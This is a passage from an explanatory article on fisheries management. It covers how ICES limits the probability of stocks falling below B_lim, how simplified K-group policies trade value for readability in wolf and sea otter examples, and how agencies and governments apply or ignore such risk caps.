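The model also assumes that the manager knows how many trout and chub there are, while biologists catch only some of the fish on each survey. ICES deals with a similar problem by setting a precautionary biomass far enough above B_lim that a stock estimated at that level is unlikely to be below B_lim, even if the estimate is wrong. For example, if the logarithm of the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate has to be about 39% above B_lim to leave a 5% chance that the true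 stock is below it.

ICES also tests fishing rules with a **management strategy evaluation**, a simulation that includes the fish, the surveys, the scientists' estimates and the resulting catches. The simulated manager is given only the estimates, while the computer records whether the true stock falls below B_lim. Such a test can still leave out important errors. According to the ICES workshop, only four of the 18 earlier evaluations repeated the full stock assessment in each simulated year. The others added random errors to the true stock instead. All of them assumed that natural mortality never changes.

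Extinction risk is harder to verify over long horizons. To verify by observation alone, at 95% confidence, that the risk over 100 years is at most 5%, biologists would need about 5,800 years of records without an extinction. In practice, they extrapolate from shorter records. ICES considers the reference points behind its catch advice valid for only about five to ten years, because climate, prey and predators change.

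Sometimes management has little influence on the risk. ICES's *EU-Norway request* examined North Sea whiting during periods when few young fish join the stock. The probability of falling below the lowest spawning biomass on record was then 7% to 8%, and cutting the fishing rate by a third or a half hardly changed it. The 2013 workshop noted that some short-lived species may have more than a 5% probability of being below B_lim even without fishing, in which case a 5% cap is infeasible.

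### Policies that managers can read

The chub policy is a table with 10,000 entries, one for each combination of trout and chub. A manager who has to defend it in public may prefer a few lines of instructions, but a simpler policy can cost more. Lucas Bair and co-authors had earlier sought a policy based only on the number of trout. With 1,500 trout in the river, that policy called for the maximum number of trips even when chub were plentiful, a case in which the 10,000-entry table calls for none. The newer policy's expected cost was 45% lower. Donovan and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on this comparison, because the earlier study used a different safety goal and older estimates.

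In *Solving constrained K-Markov decision processes*, Ferrer-Mestres and Chades (2021) try to make the simplification systematic. Their method merges the states of an MDP into at most K groups, and the policy chooses one action for each group. The constraints specify which states must be in the same group, so that managers can choose categories that make sense to them. They do not limit risk, so "constrained" has a different meaning here than in "constrained MDP".

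One test was a wolf population that managers want to keep between 500 and 1,000 animals. The original problem had 2,000 states and 11 possible culling rates. When the computer chose the groups freely, nine were enough to lose nothing. The table shows what happened when the user chose the boundaries, where the loss is the largest reduction in value from any starting state:

| Groups, by number of wolves | Culling rates | Loss |
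|---|---|---|
| 0–799, 800–1,499, 1,500–1,999 | 0%, 40%, 60% | 20% |
| 0–499, 500–999, 1,000–1,499, 1,500–1,999 | 0%, 20%, 50%, 60% | 33.4% |
| 0–399, 400–799, 800–1,199, 1,200–1,599, 1,600–1,999 | 0%, 0%, 40%, 50%, 60% | 15.7% |

The policy with four groups did worse than the one with three, probably because it culls 20% of the wolves even when only 500 are left. Cutoffs at round numbers can be poorly placed, even if they look natural to a manager.

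In a second test, with 819 states, managers protected both sea otters and northern abalone, a shellfish that otters eat. A three-group rule based only on the number of otters lost 1.65%. It called for bringing in otters when there were fewer than 200, preventing poaching when there were between 200 and 3,500, and splitting the effort between preventing poaching and controlling otters above that. A five-group rule that also used abalone density lost 25%.

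These losses are measured in expected reward, so a manager can't use them to judge whether a simplified policy would still meet a cap. Merging a dangerous state with a safer one could raise the risk sharply while barely changing the reward. A manager can check whether the policy meets the cap by calculating its risk in the original model.

### How agencies use the limits

ICES has probably gone furthest in making a probability part of routine advice. According to its *Technical Guidelines*, ICES has judged all fishing plans since 2013 by the probability that the stock falls below B_lim, using similar criteria for medium- and long-lived stocks and for short-lived species.

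ICES scientists usually compare a few simple rules by simulation, instead of searching through every possible policy as they would to solve a constrained MDP. The standard ICES rule for long-lived stocks sets a target fishing rate while the stock is large, and lowers the rate in proportion to the stock once it falls below a trigger level. If no fishing rate would bring the stock back above B_lim within the forecast period, ICES advises catching nothing. Managers can read such a rule easily, but a more flexible policy might allow larger catches at the same risk.

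Even ICES's own standard rule can fail the test. ICES (2019) simulated it for North Sea herring with the target rate and trigger level then in use, and found that the probability of falling below B_lim was above 5%. The Institute of Marine Research's 2024 evaluation, *Evaluering av forvaltningsstrategien på dypvannsreke i Barentshavet (ICES-områder 1 og 2)*, compared six rules for shrimp in the Barents Sea. The four that stopped all fishing below B_lim passed, while the two that let fishing continue at a reduced rate below the limit failed.

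ICES doesn't set a probability for every goal. In *EU request for the evaluation of the harvest control rule for sole*, it accepted a plan that fixed the yearly catch of Bay of Biscay sole at up to 4,500 tonnes. The EU had also asked about a "high probability" of reaching the target fishing rate by a given year. ICES has no criterion for what counts as high, so it reported the probability for each year and left the decision to managers.

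Governments can also set catches above the advised level. The UK government's *Assessing negotiated catch limits 2020 to 2022* says the UK is "increasingly" following ICES advice. The Fisheries Act 2020 requires fishing to restore and maintain stocks above the level that can produce the highest sustainable catch, but it doesn't specify how likely a plan must be to achieve this. A minister could therefore claim to be pursuing the objective whether they accept a plan with a 60% chance of success or insist on 95%.
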